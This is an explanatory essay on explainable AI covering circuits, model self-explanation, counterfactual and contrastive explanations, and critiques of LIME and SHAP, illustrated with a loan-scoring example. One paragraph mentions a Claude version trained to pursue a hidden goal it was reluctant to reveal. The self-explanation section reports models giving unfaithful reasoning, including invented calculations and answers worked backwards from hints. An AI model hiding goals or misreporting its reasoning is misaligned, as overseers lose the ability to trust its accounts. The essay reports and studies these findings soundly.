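If the researcher uses Sacramento as the wrong answer, switching off the Texas part removes Austin's whole lead, while switching off the capital part leaves the lead unchanged, so the capital part seems not to belong to the circuit. With Houston as the wrong answer, only the capital part seems to matter. Both measurements are correct, but each leaves out a part that helps to produce "Austin".

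A circuit found in this way partly answers the question "Why Austin rather than Sacramento?" It is still a how-explanation, because it also describes what the selected parts do and in what order, and that description can be wrong even if the right parts were selected. Anyone who reports such a circuit should name the wrong answer (here, Sacramento), because readers may otherwise assume the circuit includes everything that contributed to the output.

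### Whether an explanation has to go this deep

Kästner and Crook argue that only mechanistic interpretability can show how a complex system works as a whole. They call the usual approach in explainable AI "divide and conquer", in which researchers choose a method to suit each question and context. They accept that a method like LIME, or a statement of what would have changed a decision, can be enough in a particular case. But each method captures one kind of information, and in their view the separate results do not explain how the system's parts work together. They argue that safety requires such an explanation because nobody can test a system on every possible input.

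CLIP is a model that matches images with text. If someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP could classify the apple as a phone. A chart highlighting the label would correctly show that the label mattered, but not why CLIP relied on it instead of the fruit. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond to both images and text. This finding made it easy to explain the mistake and to predict what CLIP would do with other labelled objects.

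Rabiza reaches a similar view from the philosophy of mechanisms, whose supporters speak of "explaining why by explaining how". Once researchers know a network's components, what they do and how they are organised, they can work out what would happen if a component were missing or the input were different. Rabiza considers the objection that a network is not a real mechanism, because it is a mathematical object and its neurons are usually not separate physical parts of the computer. He replies that a description of a network can be a "mechanism sketch", which deliberately omits physical detail but can still correctly describe what the parts do.

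However, these successes cover only parts of systems. The curve circuit contains roughly 1% of InceptionV1's five to six million parameters. Rabiza thinks small, local mechanisms may be the best researchers can hope for, as in neuroscience. In some networks, each component may depend so heavily on many others that the network has no cleanly separable parts. He adds that even a complete account of the parts would not guarantee knowledge of the overall rule the system follows.

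Kästner and Crook expect some of these difficulties to shrink. The same patterns recur within a network, so researchers have less to understand than one would expect from the number of parameters. Software may automate part of the work, and findings about one language model may apply to others. Unlike neuroscientists, researchers also know every weight in the network they study and can run any experiment they like. These are good reasons to try, but Kästner and Crook show what single methods lack more convincingly than they show that mechanistic interpretability can supply it for a whole system.

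Zerilli takes the opposing view that people can often judge a decision without knowing the computation behind it. If a council bans buildings above a certain height, it only has to say that it wants to protect the area's recreational facilities and believes the ban will do so. Nobody asks for brain scans of the members who voted. Zerilli argues that machines that take over human decisions should face the same standard by default. An explanation in terms of reasons is often enough if it is brief and lets people predict the system's outputs much better than chance, even if it idealises what happens inside the system.

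Zerilli applies this to a network that told wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the picture. The explanation "It treats snow as a sign of a wolf" gives a reader enough information to reject the classification without mentioning weights or layers. Zerilli does not deny that deeper explanations are sometimes necessary. Engineers need them to repair faults, and sometimes a reason is accurate but baffling. For instance, a system may link asthma with recovery from pneumonia, when the likely cause is that asthma patients receive more aggressive treatment. Someone judging the system's advice would also need to know about the treatment.

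Zerilli's standard is about justification, and a false how-explanation can meet it. He considers a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race, but does not use race. An explanation that cited race might still predict the model's scores. Zerilli concedes that this explanation would be somewhat misleading, but considers it valuable if it predicts accurately. It is false as a description of the model's process. Comparing two prisoners of different races with the same age and record would show the error, because the model would give them the same score while the explanation would predict different ones. Tests of simulatability, which measure how well people predict a model's outputs, can miss such errors if they leave out cases like this.

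The two sides have different uses in mind, so they disagree less than they seem to. Kästner and Crook accept that their approach may be worth the effort only when the stakes are high, and Zerilli writes mainly for people assessing a single decision. An applicant who is refused a loan can challenge the bank's rule without a circuit diagram of the model, but an engineer who has to predict how the model will treat a new kind of applicant has much more reason to want one.

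However, Zerilli assumed that machine-learning systems were too simple to have deceptive motives, so people could take their good faith for granted. That assumption has become harder to defend. In 2025, Anthropic described a version of Claude that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and that was reluctant to reveal it when they asked directly. An explanation in terms of reasons therefore needs more checking when the system itself supplies the reasons.

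### When the model explains itself

The easiest way to get a how-explanation from a language model is to ask it for one. This *self-explanation* is usually fluent and may well sound right. Anthropic's researchers compared one with the computation it was supposed to describe.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Tracing showed two paths running in parallel. One estimated the total at around 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. The paths then combined to give 95. The estimate only has to be rough, because 95 is the closest number ending in 5 to any total from 91 to 99.

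When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add it to 3 and 5. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing them. The mismatch can be explained without assuming that the model intended to deceive. Its reply shows that 95 is correct, so it could justify the answer, but it misdescribes how the model got there.

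The traced account is one of several possible descriptions of how language models add. A research summary from IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, reports that a team found numbers arranged along a helix inside language models. One component of the helix grows steadily with the size of the number, and others repeat in cycles, including one of length 10 for the last digit. When the team altered a model's internal activity to match a different number, the output changed accordingly. The growing component would suit a rough estimate and the cycle of 10 would suit the last digit, so the two accounts may describe similar processes at different levels. Both rest on evidence from inside the models, unlike the story about carrying the 1.

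Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This is different from an explanation given afterwards, because the model uses its own earlier words as input when it produces the next ones. The written steps can therefore be part of the process. Anthropic looked at three kinds of case to see whether they were:

- For a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the tracing found features for an intermediate step, the square root of 64. The written reasoning matched the computation.
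- For the cosine of a large number, which the model could not easily work out, the text sometimes claimed a calculation of which the researchers found no trace.
- When the prompt hinted at an answer, the model sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted result.

The hinted problems are stronger evidence than the cosine case, because the researchers saw a different process at work in them. In the cosine case, they only failed to find the claimed process, using a method that captures a fraction of what the model computes. The cases show that written reasoning can match the computation and that it can be made up, but not how often either happens. Anthropic says only that both failures happen "sometimes". Newer models may behave differently, and many write far longer chains of reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic said that its method would have to improve before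 it could handle chains of thousands of words.

Anyone who reports a model's own account should therefore present it as text the model produced, not as a record of the model's internal computation. Repeating the question with a hint at a wrong answer, as in the hinted problems, is a way to check the account without access to the network. If the model now gives that answer and supports it with steps that leave out the hint, those steps do not describe how it reached the answer.

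## Giving a why-explanation

Once the bank knows what the applicant is comparing her refusal with, it can look for a why-explanation in four steps:

1. State the fact (the refusal) and the foil, which may be a loan for her or the loan that her sister got.
2. Find out how her case differs from one in which the foil occurs. Her sister's application is a real case of this kind. If there is no real case, the bank can construct one by changing the applicant's figures until the score reaches 10.
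3. Select which differences to mention.
4. Check that they make the difference. With only those values changed, the model should output the foil. If the explanation names several factors, put each one back in turn, and leave out any that the result does not depend on.

The check matters because two cases can differ in ways that don't help explain the result. Suppose a neighbour who earns €60,000, has no savings and has never missed a payment also applied. He scores 12 and gets the loan. He differs from the applicant in all three inputs, but she has more savings, which can't help explain why she did worse. His income or his payment record alone would have raised her score to 11, so either is a correct answer.

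Sometimes no single difference is enough. The applicant's cousin has also missed one payment, but earns €50,000, has €15,000 in savings and scores 10.5. The applicant would have scored 9 with the cousin's income and 8.5 with the cousin's savings, so the explanation has to include both differences.

### Lipton's condition and Miller's model

The procedure follows Lipton's *difference condition*. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one has to cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of not-Q. Roughly, a corresponding event is one that would have contributed to Q in the way the cause contributed to P. Lipton's example is a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine came this year and not in other years, while the failure to build up reserves may explain why it struck India and not other countries.

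The condition explains why the applicant's missed payment is a good answer when she compares herself with her friend but not with her sister. Her sister also missed a payment, which is a corresponding event.

"Corresponding" is the vaguest word in the condition. In the 2021 paper, Miller made it more exact with *structural causal models*. These consist of variables and, for each variable that depends on others, an equation that gives its value. An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value and recalculates whatever depends on it, to find out what would have happened otherwise. The loan model fits this format because the application supplies three variables, the formula gives the score, and the threshold gives the decision.

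In Miller's version, a contrastive explanation pairs the actual values of variables, which helped cause the fact, with different values of the same variables, which would help cause the foil. "One missed payment, as opposed to none" is such a pair, but "one missed payment, as opposed to more savings" is not, because it mixes two variables.

Miller also separates two kinds of question. "Why did you refuse me rather than accept me?" has a hypothetical foil, since the bank can't both refuse and accept one application, and somebody has to choose the alternative values. "Why did you refuse me but accept my sister?" compares two decisions that the bank actually made, so the values come from the sister's application and the bank has much less room to choose them.

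### Choosing among true answers

A *counterfactual explanation* answers a hypothetical question by stating a change to the input that would have led to a different output. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such explanations for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Their central idea is the "closest possible world", the smallest change that would produce the outcome someone wants. They also accept that a range of different changes may be more helpful than the smallest one.

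Any one of three changes would have got the applicant her loan. Which is smallest depends on how the bank compares euros with missed payments. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) reports that researchers have mostly settled on dividing each change by the feature's typical spread in the training data. The table does this for two invented banks that use the same formula. Bank A's applicants typically vary by €20,000 in income and €5,000 in savings, and Bank B's by €10,000 in income and €20,000 in savings. Missed payments vary by one at both.

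| Change | New score | Size at Bank A | Size at Bank B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from €40,000 to €55,000 | 10 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Savings from €10,000 to €20,000 | 10 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Missed payments from 1 to 0 | 11 | 1 | 1 |

Bank A would tell the applicant about her income, and Bank B about her savings. Barocas and colleagues object that a scale taken from other people's data doesn't reflect how hard the change would be for her.

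Combinations of changes work too. If distance is measured as a straight line in plain euros, the closest change to income and savings is about €4,700 more income and €6,900 more savings. Its distance is roughly €8,300, compared with €10,000 for savings alone, but she would have to change two things instead of one.

*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) confirms that many of the usual criteria conflict in this way. It describes a method that discards a counterfactual if another is better on at least one criterion and equal on the rest. The user then chooses from the remaining counterfactuals, called the *Pareto front*. If the criteria are straight-line distance and the number of features changed, the method keeps the mixture and the option of changing savings alone. It discards the option of changing income alone, which would be useful to an applicant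 who was about to get a large pay rise.

A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the need for judgement. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) sets out properties one might want from a method for producing counterfactuals, and proves that no method can have all of them. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) compares the output of ten existing counterfactual algorithms for one applicant in an Australian credit dataset, and finds that their explanations vary widely.

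The bank should therefore choose its answer based on what the applicant wants to do with it. If the bank doesn't know, it can mention both the savings and the missed payment, and add that either change would have been enough.

A true counterfactual can still mislead. Suppose the formula also took three points off everyone in a certain district. A man there who earns €40,000, has €10,000 in savings and has missed no payments would score 8. The bank could tell him, correctly, that he would have got the loan with €10,000 more income. This passes the check in step 4, but he would also have got the loan at a different address, which he would surely want to know. Barocas and colleagues have the same worry about race, because a method that looks for whatever is easiest to change can hide that a decision depended largely on something the person can't change.

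In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) studied whether an outside auditor could catch a company that deliberately cherry-picks its explanations. They found that this can be difficult even for an auditor with full access to the procedure that generates the explanations, because honest explanations already vary a great deal in how close, plausible and short they are, often by more than the effect of cherry-picking. An auditor who suspects that the district matters would do better to change the district in some applications and run the model again.

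### Sufficient sets and reversing sets

Another approach is to list all the minimal answers. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, developed a way of doing this for models that one can express in formal logic. They define two kinds of explanation:

- An *abductive explanation* is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take.
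- A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set of features such that some change to them, with the rest held fixed, gives a different output.

Under the rule "approve if A and (B or C)", where A is a steady job, B is savings and C is a guarantor, an applicant who has all three is approved. The job and the savings are enough for approval, and so are the job and the guarantor, so the abductive explanations are {A, B} and {A, C}. Losing the job would reverse the result, and so would losing both the savings and the guarantor, so the contrastive explanations are {A} and {B, C}.

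Each family determines the other, because each consists of the other's minimal hitting sets. A *hitting set* for a family of sets contains at least one member of every set in the family, and it is minimal if removing any member would leave some set without one. The minimal hitting sets for {A, B} and {A, C} are {A}, because A belongs to both, and {B, C}, because B belongs to the first and C to the second. Conversely, the minimal hitting sets for {A} and {B, C} are {A, B} and {A, C}. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that this relationship holds for every model their logic can represent. Intuitively, a change that alters the output must touch every sufficient set, because any set left untouched would still guarantee the original output.

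Changing any one of the refused applicant's three inputs can reverse the refusal, so her contrastive explanations are {income}, {savings} and {missed payments}. A why-explanation in this sense must share at least one input with each of these sets, so hers consists of all three inputs.

Their "why" asks what guarantees the output and names no foil, so it is not contrastive. It isn't a request for a how-explanation either, since the answer leaves out what the model does with the values. Their "why not" is contrastive, but in the basic version the foil is any other output. Suppose the bank can refuse a loan, grant it at 9% interest or grant it at 4%. "Why did I not get 4%?" then has a specific foil, and the relation between the two families no longer holds. A similar search still works, which finds values that would give 4% and then restores the applicant's own values one at a time wherever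 4% remains possible. The answer consists of the applicant's values that the search cannot restore.

A contrastive explanation of this kind also names features without giving amounts. The explanation {savings} means that some change in savings would reverse the refusal. The change would obviously have to be an increase, but the bank still has to add the amount, such as "€10,000 more".

Ignatiev and colleagues listed every explanation of both kinds for models trained on six datasets. They describe the models, which were ensembles of small decision trees, as medium-sized. Listing the explanations took an average of 0.1 to about 17 seconds per case, depending on the dataset. In the German credit data, the average case had about 67 contrastive explanations, far too many to include in a letter to a customer.

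Such a list can still be valuable to an engineer. One model distinguished real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For a real 6, changing a single pixel near the edge could reverse the result, while pixels in the middle mattered only in pairs. The program that generated the fakes sometimes left grey pixels at the edges, and the model had learned to rely on this defect.

### Stating what the cases share

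A difference often matters only because of what the two cases have in common. In *Why this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) built this into a logical framework for questions of the form "Why P but not Q?" An answer has three parts: something true of the fact's case, something true of the foil's case, and a context that both share. The context and the part about the fact must together guarantee P and rule out Q. The context and the part about the foil must together guarantee Q and rule out P. The best answer is the shortest one or, among equally short answers, the one with more in the shared context.

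For the applicant and her friend, the explanation would be, "You both earn €40,000 and have €10,000 in savings. You have missed a payment, which means a refusal, and your friend has not, which means a loan." This is better than "because you missed a payment", which could suggest that one missed payment always leads to refusal. Someone with the same savings who earned €60,000 could miss a payment and still score 11.

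When there is only one case, Geibinger and colleagues offer two definitions, which can give different answers. In their example, the question is why a large bird with a beak pouch, a white body and webbed feet but no grey wing is a pelican and not a seagull. One classifier calls any bird with a beak pouch a pelican. Another calls a bird a seagull if it has no pouch, is small, and has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet.

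Looking for the smallest change gives the answer that the bird has a pouch and is large, and would be a seagull if it had no pouch and were small. Looking for the shortest reasons gives the answer that it has a pouch, and would be a seagull if it had no pouch, were small and had a grey wing. The smallest-change answer includes size even though size doesn't help to make the bird a pelican. The shortest-reasons answer suggests that the wing would have to turn grey, although the white body and webbed feet would already be enough.

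Combining them avoids both mistakes: "It is a pelican because of the pouch. To be a seagull it would need to have no pouch and be small." The framework is more useful as a guide to wording than as a tool for large models. Several of its computational problems are in a class that computer scientists believe is harder than NP, and the software is a prototype for formulas in propositional logic.

### When an explanation becomes advice

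People often treat a counterfactual as a plan. Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions behind this practice. The same assumptions affect the short lists of reasons that American lenders must send to applicants they refuse.

One is that a change in a feature corresponds to an action. In their example, a lender considers income and length of employment. Somebody who hears only that he needs a higher income may take a better-paid job, which resets his length of employment to zero and may lead to another refusal. If he waits for a pay rise instead, both figures go up, and he may need a smaller rise than the lender stated. Similarly, under the loan formula, if the applicant got a rise of €6,000 and could save all of it for a year, she would score exactly 10, although she would not have expected that from either "€15,000 more income" or "€10,000 more savings".

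They also question the assumption that one can compare features using only the training data. That assumption led Bank A and Bank B to give different advice. Another assumption is that the features matter only to this decision. But a person who wants a new job for its health insurance would be foolish to turn it down just to lengthen his employment record.

The fourth assumption is that the model is stable, *monotonic* and limited to two outcomes. Lenders regularly retrain their models, so a recommended change may no longer work by the time an applicant has made it. Wachter and colleagues therefore want the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise the lender must keep. In a monotonic model, moving a feature in the recommended direction never makes the outcome worse. A model without that property might favour people with two to four years in their job over people with five, so an applicant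 could overshoot. When loans are offered at different interest rates, there are more than two outcomes, and a borrower who would accept only a low rate learns little from hearing how to qualify for a high one.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) addresses the same problem. If a counterfactual tells an applicant that a certain income is enough, a complex model may still reject her at a higher income, or at that same income two years later, though she will naturally assume otherwise. The paper proposes that each counterfactual come with a card giving an interpretation that is valid for that model.

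These objections apply to using a counterfactual as advice, and most of them do not make it false as an explanation. "With no missed payment, you would have got the loan" describes a decision the bank has already made, so it stays true even if the bank retrains its model. "If you save €10,000 more, you will get the loan" is a prediction, which the bank should make only if it is prepared to honour it.

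Letting people explore the model themselves would solve part of the problem, since the applicant knows her own circumstances better than the bank. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) recommends letting people ask for several counterfactuals and tailor them to their needs. It also notes that this poses a privacy risk and that people may not know which questions to ask, especially if they can ask only a few. Barocas and colleagues add that someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model, so companies have a reason to refuse. At a minimum, they want lenders to disclose the method used to generate explanations. They also suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like a lawyer's duty to a client.

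### Whether a model has causes

Lipton and Miller both define explanations in terms of causes. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, argues that causal terms are the wrong ones for machine learning. Training fits a mathematical function to data, and that function is an abstract object. Running the model on a computer involves causal processes, but a bug or a hardware fault can make a run go wrong without changing the abstract model. If he is right, the applicant's missed payment did not, strictly speaking, cause her score of 7, because the parts of a formula do not cause its output.

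Buijsman thinks that *counterfactual dependence*, meaning that the output could have been different if the input had been different, can serve the same purpose. Such claims are hard to make sense of in pure mathematics, because 2 + 2 could not have been 5, but one can run a model on another input. He argues that the philosopher James Woodward's conditions for an intervention still make sense without the word "cause", as long as the dependence runs in only one direction.

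That last condition is difficult to meet, because equations can be solved in either direction. Given a score of 7, savings of 1 and one missed payment, one can calculate that the applicant's income is 4. Yet her income helps explain her score, not the other way round. Some philosophers reply that an input determines the output, while many inputs would give the same output. Buijsman finds this inadequate, because methods for generating counterfactuals start from a desired output and, given a measure of distance, return one particular input.

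Buijsman's own solution is that explanations get their direction from the order of execution. A program reads the income before it calculates the score, and overwriting the score during a run doesn't change the income. This is convincing for single decisions, but it reintroduces causes, because he allows that the direction may come from the causal order of events in the computers that run the model. It also doesn't cover every explanation. A well-known theorem shows that no model can satisfy three common measures of fairness at once, except in special cases. The theorem explains why fairness on one measure goes with unfairness on another, but it describes no sequence of steps. Buijsman accepts that such explanations must get their direction from something else.

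All four steps of the procedure still work despite his objection. The check in step 4 only requires someone to change a value and run the model again. Lipton's "cause of P" becomes a value on which the output depends, and Miller's equations can represent that dependence whether or not it is causal.

The bank still needs real causes when a run goes wrong. If its system refuses somebody whose figures add up to 11, the formula cannot explain the refusal, so the explanation must come from the computer, the software or the clerk who typed in the application.

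## What a feature-influence chart says, and the two ways to read it

Checking a why-explanation requires changing a value and running the model again. Much of the software for explaining models produces a feature-influence chart instead. Readers can take such a chart as a how-explanation ("This is how the model built up the score") or as a why-explanation ("These are the reasons for this decision rather than the other").

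*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, encourages both readings. It opens with the importance of understanding "why a model makes a certain prediction". But when Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values, they write that these "explain how to get from the base value", which is the average prediction, to the model's output. Whether either description is accurate depends on how SHAP calculates the bars in the chart.

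### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) builds a simple model that imitates the original one around a single case. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) calls this aim *local fidelity*. The method runs the original model but does not look inside it:

1. Make many variants of the case. With a text, this means leaving out words, and with a photograph, replacing patches with an average of the pixels around them.
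2. Run the original model on each variant.
3. Give more weight to the variants that are closest to the case.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear formula, to the results.
5. Show the formula's coefficients as bars.

In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

L measures how badly g approximates the original model f, with weights π that are larger for nearby variants. Ω penalises complexity, which keeps the number of bars small.

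The bank's formula is linear. If LIME varied the applicant's figures and fitted a line to the scores, with no penalty, it would return the formula's own weights, which are 2 for income, 3 for savings and −4 for missed payments. Every other applicant would get the same chart. These bars are slopes, so the bar for income means that a higher income would raise the applicant's score, not that her current income helped her. If someone fitted LIME to the decisions instead of the scores, and none of the variants reached a score of 10, every bar would be zero.

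With other models, the imitation can be wrong even for the case it is meant to explain. For example, a rule might give 1 if a case has both A and B, and 0 otherwise. For a case with both, LIME could make variants without A, without B and without either, and the rule gives all three 0. If the case and its variants count equally, the best-fitting line is −0.25 + 0.5A + 0.5B, which gives the case 0.75 instead of 1. Weighting the case more heavily would reduce the error, but Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weights are a rule of thumb. A reader who takes a LIME chart as a how-explanation learns how the imitation works, which may not be how the model works.

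### Shapley values

The Shapley value, the game-theory method behind SHAP, dates from a 1953 paper. In a model, the players are the input features, and the payout they share is the difference between the output for the case and the average output for a reference group, such as all past applicants. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Start from the reference group's average output.
2. Put in the case's own values one feature at a time, while the remaining features keep values from the reference group. Record how much the average output changes at each step.
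3. Do this for every order of the features, and average the changes that belong to each feature.

For a feature i, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i. The value v(S) is the average output when the features in S have the case's values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i.

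The reference average and all the bars always add up to the model's output, a property called *completeness*. Lundberg and Lee prove that, for a given v, Shapley values are the only bars with this property and two others they consider desirable. They also show that LIME's fitting procedure produces Shapley values if it uses a particular set of weights.

For a linear model with independent features, the formula becomes very simple:

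bar = weight × (value − reference average)

When the applicant's income replaces the average income, the term 2 × the average income in the score becomes 2 × her income. This changes the score by the same amount whichever features were replaced before, so no averaging is needed.

### One refusal, two charts

Suppose the bank's average applicant earns €50,000, has €20,000 in savings and has missed two payments, which gives a score of 8. Suppose also that the people it accepted by a small margin earn €35,000 on average, with €15,000 in savings and no missed payments, which gives 11.5. The refused applicant earns €40,000, has €10,000 in savings and has missed one payment, so she gets these two charts:

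| Reference group | Reference score | Income | Savings | Missed payments | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 8 | −2 | −3 | +4 | 7 |
| Applicants just above the line | 11.5 | +1 | −1.5 | −4 | 7 |

Both charts are correct, but their bars for missed payments point in opposite directions because her one missed payment is fewer than the average applicant has and more than the accepted group has. A clerk who saw only the first chart might tell her that her payment record helped, but she would have scored 11 and got the loan if she had missed no payments.

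Neither chart is an accurate how-explanation. The bank's program multiplied her three figures by their weights and added the results. It did not calculate an average or look at anybody else's application. The terms of her sum, 8, 3 and −4, appear as bars only if the reference is an imaginary applicant with no income, no savings and no missed payments. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, reports that all-zeros references like this are common in practice.

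The why-reading works better, as long as the reader knows which scores are being compared. The first chart shows why the score was 7 rather than 8, but a score of 8 would also have meant a refusal. The second shows why it was 7 rather than 11.5, which is much closer to what a refused applicant wants to know.

### The reference group as an unstated foil

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, argue that people should treat Shapley charts as contrastive explanations and choose the reference group to suit the question. If a student wants to know why a program graded her work B+, they suggest comparing it with work that got A−, the next grade up, rather than with everybody's work. This fits Lipton's requirement, quoted by Miller, that the fact and the foil should have largely similar histories.

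The core of their argument is a proof that a chart for a reference group is the average of the charts for its individual members. The applicant's bars for income, savings and missed payments are 0, 0 and −4 when her friend is the only reference, and −3, 0 and 0 when her sister is. Both charts agree with the why-explanations for the same comparisons. With a single reference, any feature that has the same value in both cases gets a bar of zero, so it cannot appear as a reason for the difference.

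Miller uses LIME as an example of *causal attribution*, which he distinguishes from contrastive explanation. An attribution for a picture of a crow might highlight its beak, feathers, wings and feet. That is a poor answer to someone asking why the bird is not a magpie, because magpies have all of those too. A Shapley chart with one magpie as its reference would give zero to any feature the model represents identically for both birds.

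Averaging over a reference group can hide what caused the difference in each comparison. If the group consists of the applicant's friend and sister, her bars are −1.5, 0 and −2. The chart makes it look as if income and missed payments each had a moderate effect, although each comparison has only one cause. Positive and negative bars can also cancel out. In Merrick and Taly's explanation of a prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in one hour, the hour of the day had an average bar of only about 3, while temperature had 47. But the hour had the largest bar in more than 60% of the individual comparisons. Its average was small because the bar was sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

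Merrick and Taly also explained why a model trained on data from the lender Lending Club had rejected an applicant with a high income. The model put the applicant's risk of default at 0.28, while the average for all applicants was 0.14. In the chart comparing this person with all applicants, the bars for credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio were 0.00. In the chart comparing the same person with accepted applicants, whose average risk was 0.05, those bars were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Recently opened accounts had the largest bar in both charts, at about 0.1, so changing the reference group did not change the main reason. But the three features that had seemed irrelevant in the first chart accounted for about 30% of the difference between the applicant's risk and the average for accepted applicants.

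Software often calculates the bars from a sample of the reference group, which adds random error. When Merrick and Taly used 100 sampled references for the bicycle prediction, the bar for the hour was −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. They recommend showing such intervals.

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) accept that one can read a Shapley chart as an answer to "Why this output rather than the average output?", but they doubt that anyone wants to ask that question. There may be no possible case whose output equals the average, so the average may not be what any sensible person expected. Merrick and Taly's method deals with this objection if someone chooses the references to suit the applicant's question, but it does not help someone reading a chart made with the software's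 default setting.

Kumar and colleagues raise another objection, which a better reference group does not resolve. Each bar averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could be added. Putting one reference value back into the finished case gives only one of the steps in that average. In a linear model all of a feature's steps are the same size, so that one step equals the bar, but in other models the two can differ.

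### Different rules behind the same chart

Suppose features A and B are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of each other. One model outputs 1 if A and B are both 1, and 0 otherwise. Another outputs the score −0.5 + 0.75A + 0.75B. Both models have an average output of 0.25, and both output 1 in a case where A and B are both 1.

In the first model, putting in A raises the average from 0.25 to 0.5, and putting in B then raises it to 1. A therefore adds 0.25 if it goes in first and, by symmetry, 0.5 if it goes in second, so its bar is 0.375. B's bar is the same. In the second model, each bar is 0.75 × (1 − 0.5), which is also 0.375. The charts are identical, but the models respond differently when B changes to 0:

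| | Average | Bar for A | Bar for B | Output for the case | Output with B = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only if A and B | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.5 + 0.75A + 0.75B | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 1 | 0.25 |

Subtracting B's bar to predict the new output gives 0.625, which is wrong for both models. In the linear model, 0.625 is the score when B equals its average of 0.5, a value B never takes. So this chart isn't enough to work out the mechanism or the effect of removing B.

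A more suitable foil only partly solves the problem. Suppose the reference is a single case in which A and B are both 0, so the question is "Why 1 rather than 0?" The rules "A and B" and "A or B" then both give bars of 0.5 for A and 0.5 for B, even though losing either feature would bring the output down to 0 under the first rule, while the case would have to lose both under the second. If A is a job and B is a guarantor, an applicant would want to know which rule the bank uses.

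Kumar and colleagues use an example from Lipton to make a related point. A beetle grows long wings if the temperature is right and it has at least one of two mutations. A beetle with both mutations would still have grown long wings if it had lacked one of them, so temperature is a better explanation than either mutation. With a reference beetle that lacks all three factors, the Shapley values are 2/3 for temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. The ranking is sensible, but the chart does not show that removing either mutation alone would have made no difference.

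The bars can also be equal when the inputs are very different. Kumar and colleagues show that if a model multiplies independent inputs that all average zero, every input gets an equal share of the output. For inputs of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each bar is 0.5.

Critics who work with formal logic object that a feature can get a bar even if it played no part in the decision. They call a feature relevant if its value belongs to at least one minimal set of values that guarantees the output. Suppose a bank lends to anyone who owns a house or has a guarantor, and an applicant owns a house but has no guarantor. Owning a house is enough to get the loan, so the lack of a guarantor is irrelevant. If half of all applicants own a house and, independently, half have a guarantor, the average output is 0.75. The house gets a bar of 0.375, and the lack of a guarantor gets one of −0.125.

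*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant feature can get a value of zero while an irrelevant one gets a nonzero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables. Boolean functions have only yes-or-no inputs and outputs.

The −0.125 is defensible as an account of the difference from the average, because somebody who knew only that the applicant had no guarantor would lower their estimate of her chances. But it is wrong as a reason for the bank's decision. These proofs show that such failures can happen, but not how often. Ignatiev and colleagues found a strong correlation between contrastive explanations and SHAP in their experiments, which is some reassurance about typical charts but does not guarantee that the chart for one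 applicant is right.

### When inputs are correlated

While calculating a Shapley value, the software has to fill in the features whose values it has not yet added from the case. The *interventional* version takes the missing values from the reference group regardless of the values already added. The *conditional* version takes them only from members of the group who match the case on the features already added. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only when the features are independent.

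Merrick and Taly illustrate the difference with a removal company. In its records, 90% of applicants are men, half of all applicants are good lifters, and every good lifter is a man. One model hires only men, and another hires only men who lift well. The table shows the bars that four methods give to a man who lifts well. QII and IME are older Shapley methods that use other reference groups.

| Model and feature | SHAP, conditional | KernelSHAP, interventional | QII | IME |
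|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hire men": male | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| "Hire men": lifting | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "Hire men who lift well": male | 0.028 | 0.050 | 0.075 | 0.375 |
| "Hire men who lift well": lifting | 0.472 | 0.450 | 0.475 | 0.375 |

The "hire men" model ignores lifting, but the conditional version of the chart gives lifting as large a bar as sex. An applicant who lifts well must be a man, so learning that he lifts well raises the predicted output. An auditor who trusted this chart could think that the company's discriminatory model relied partly on skill.

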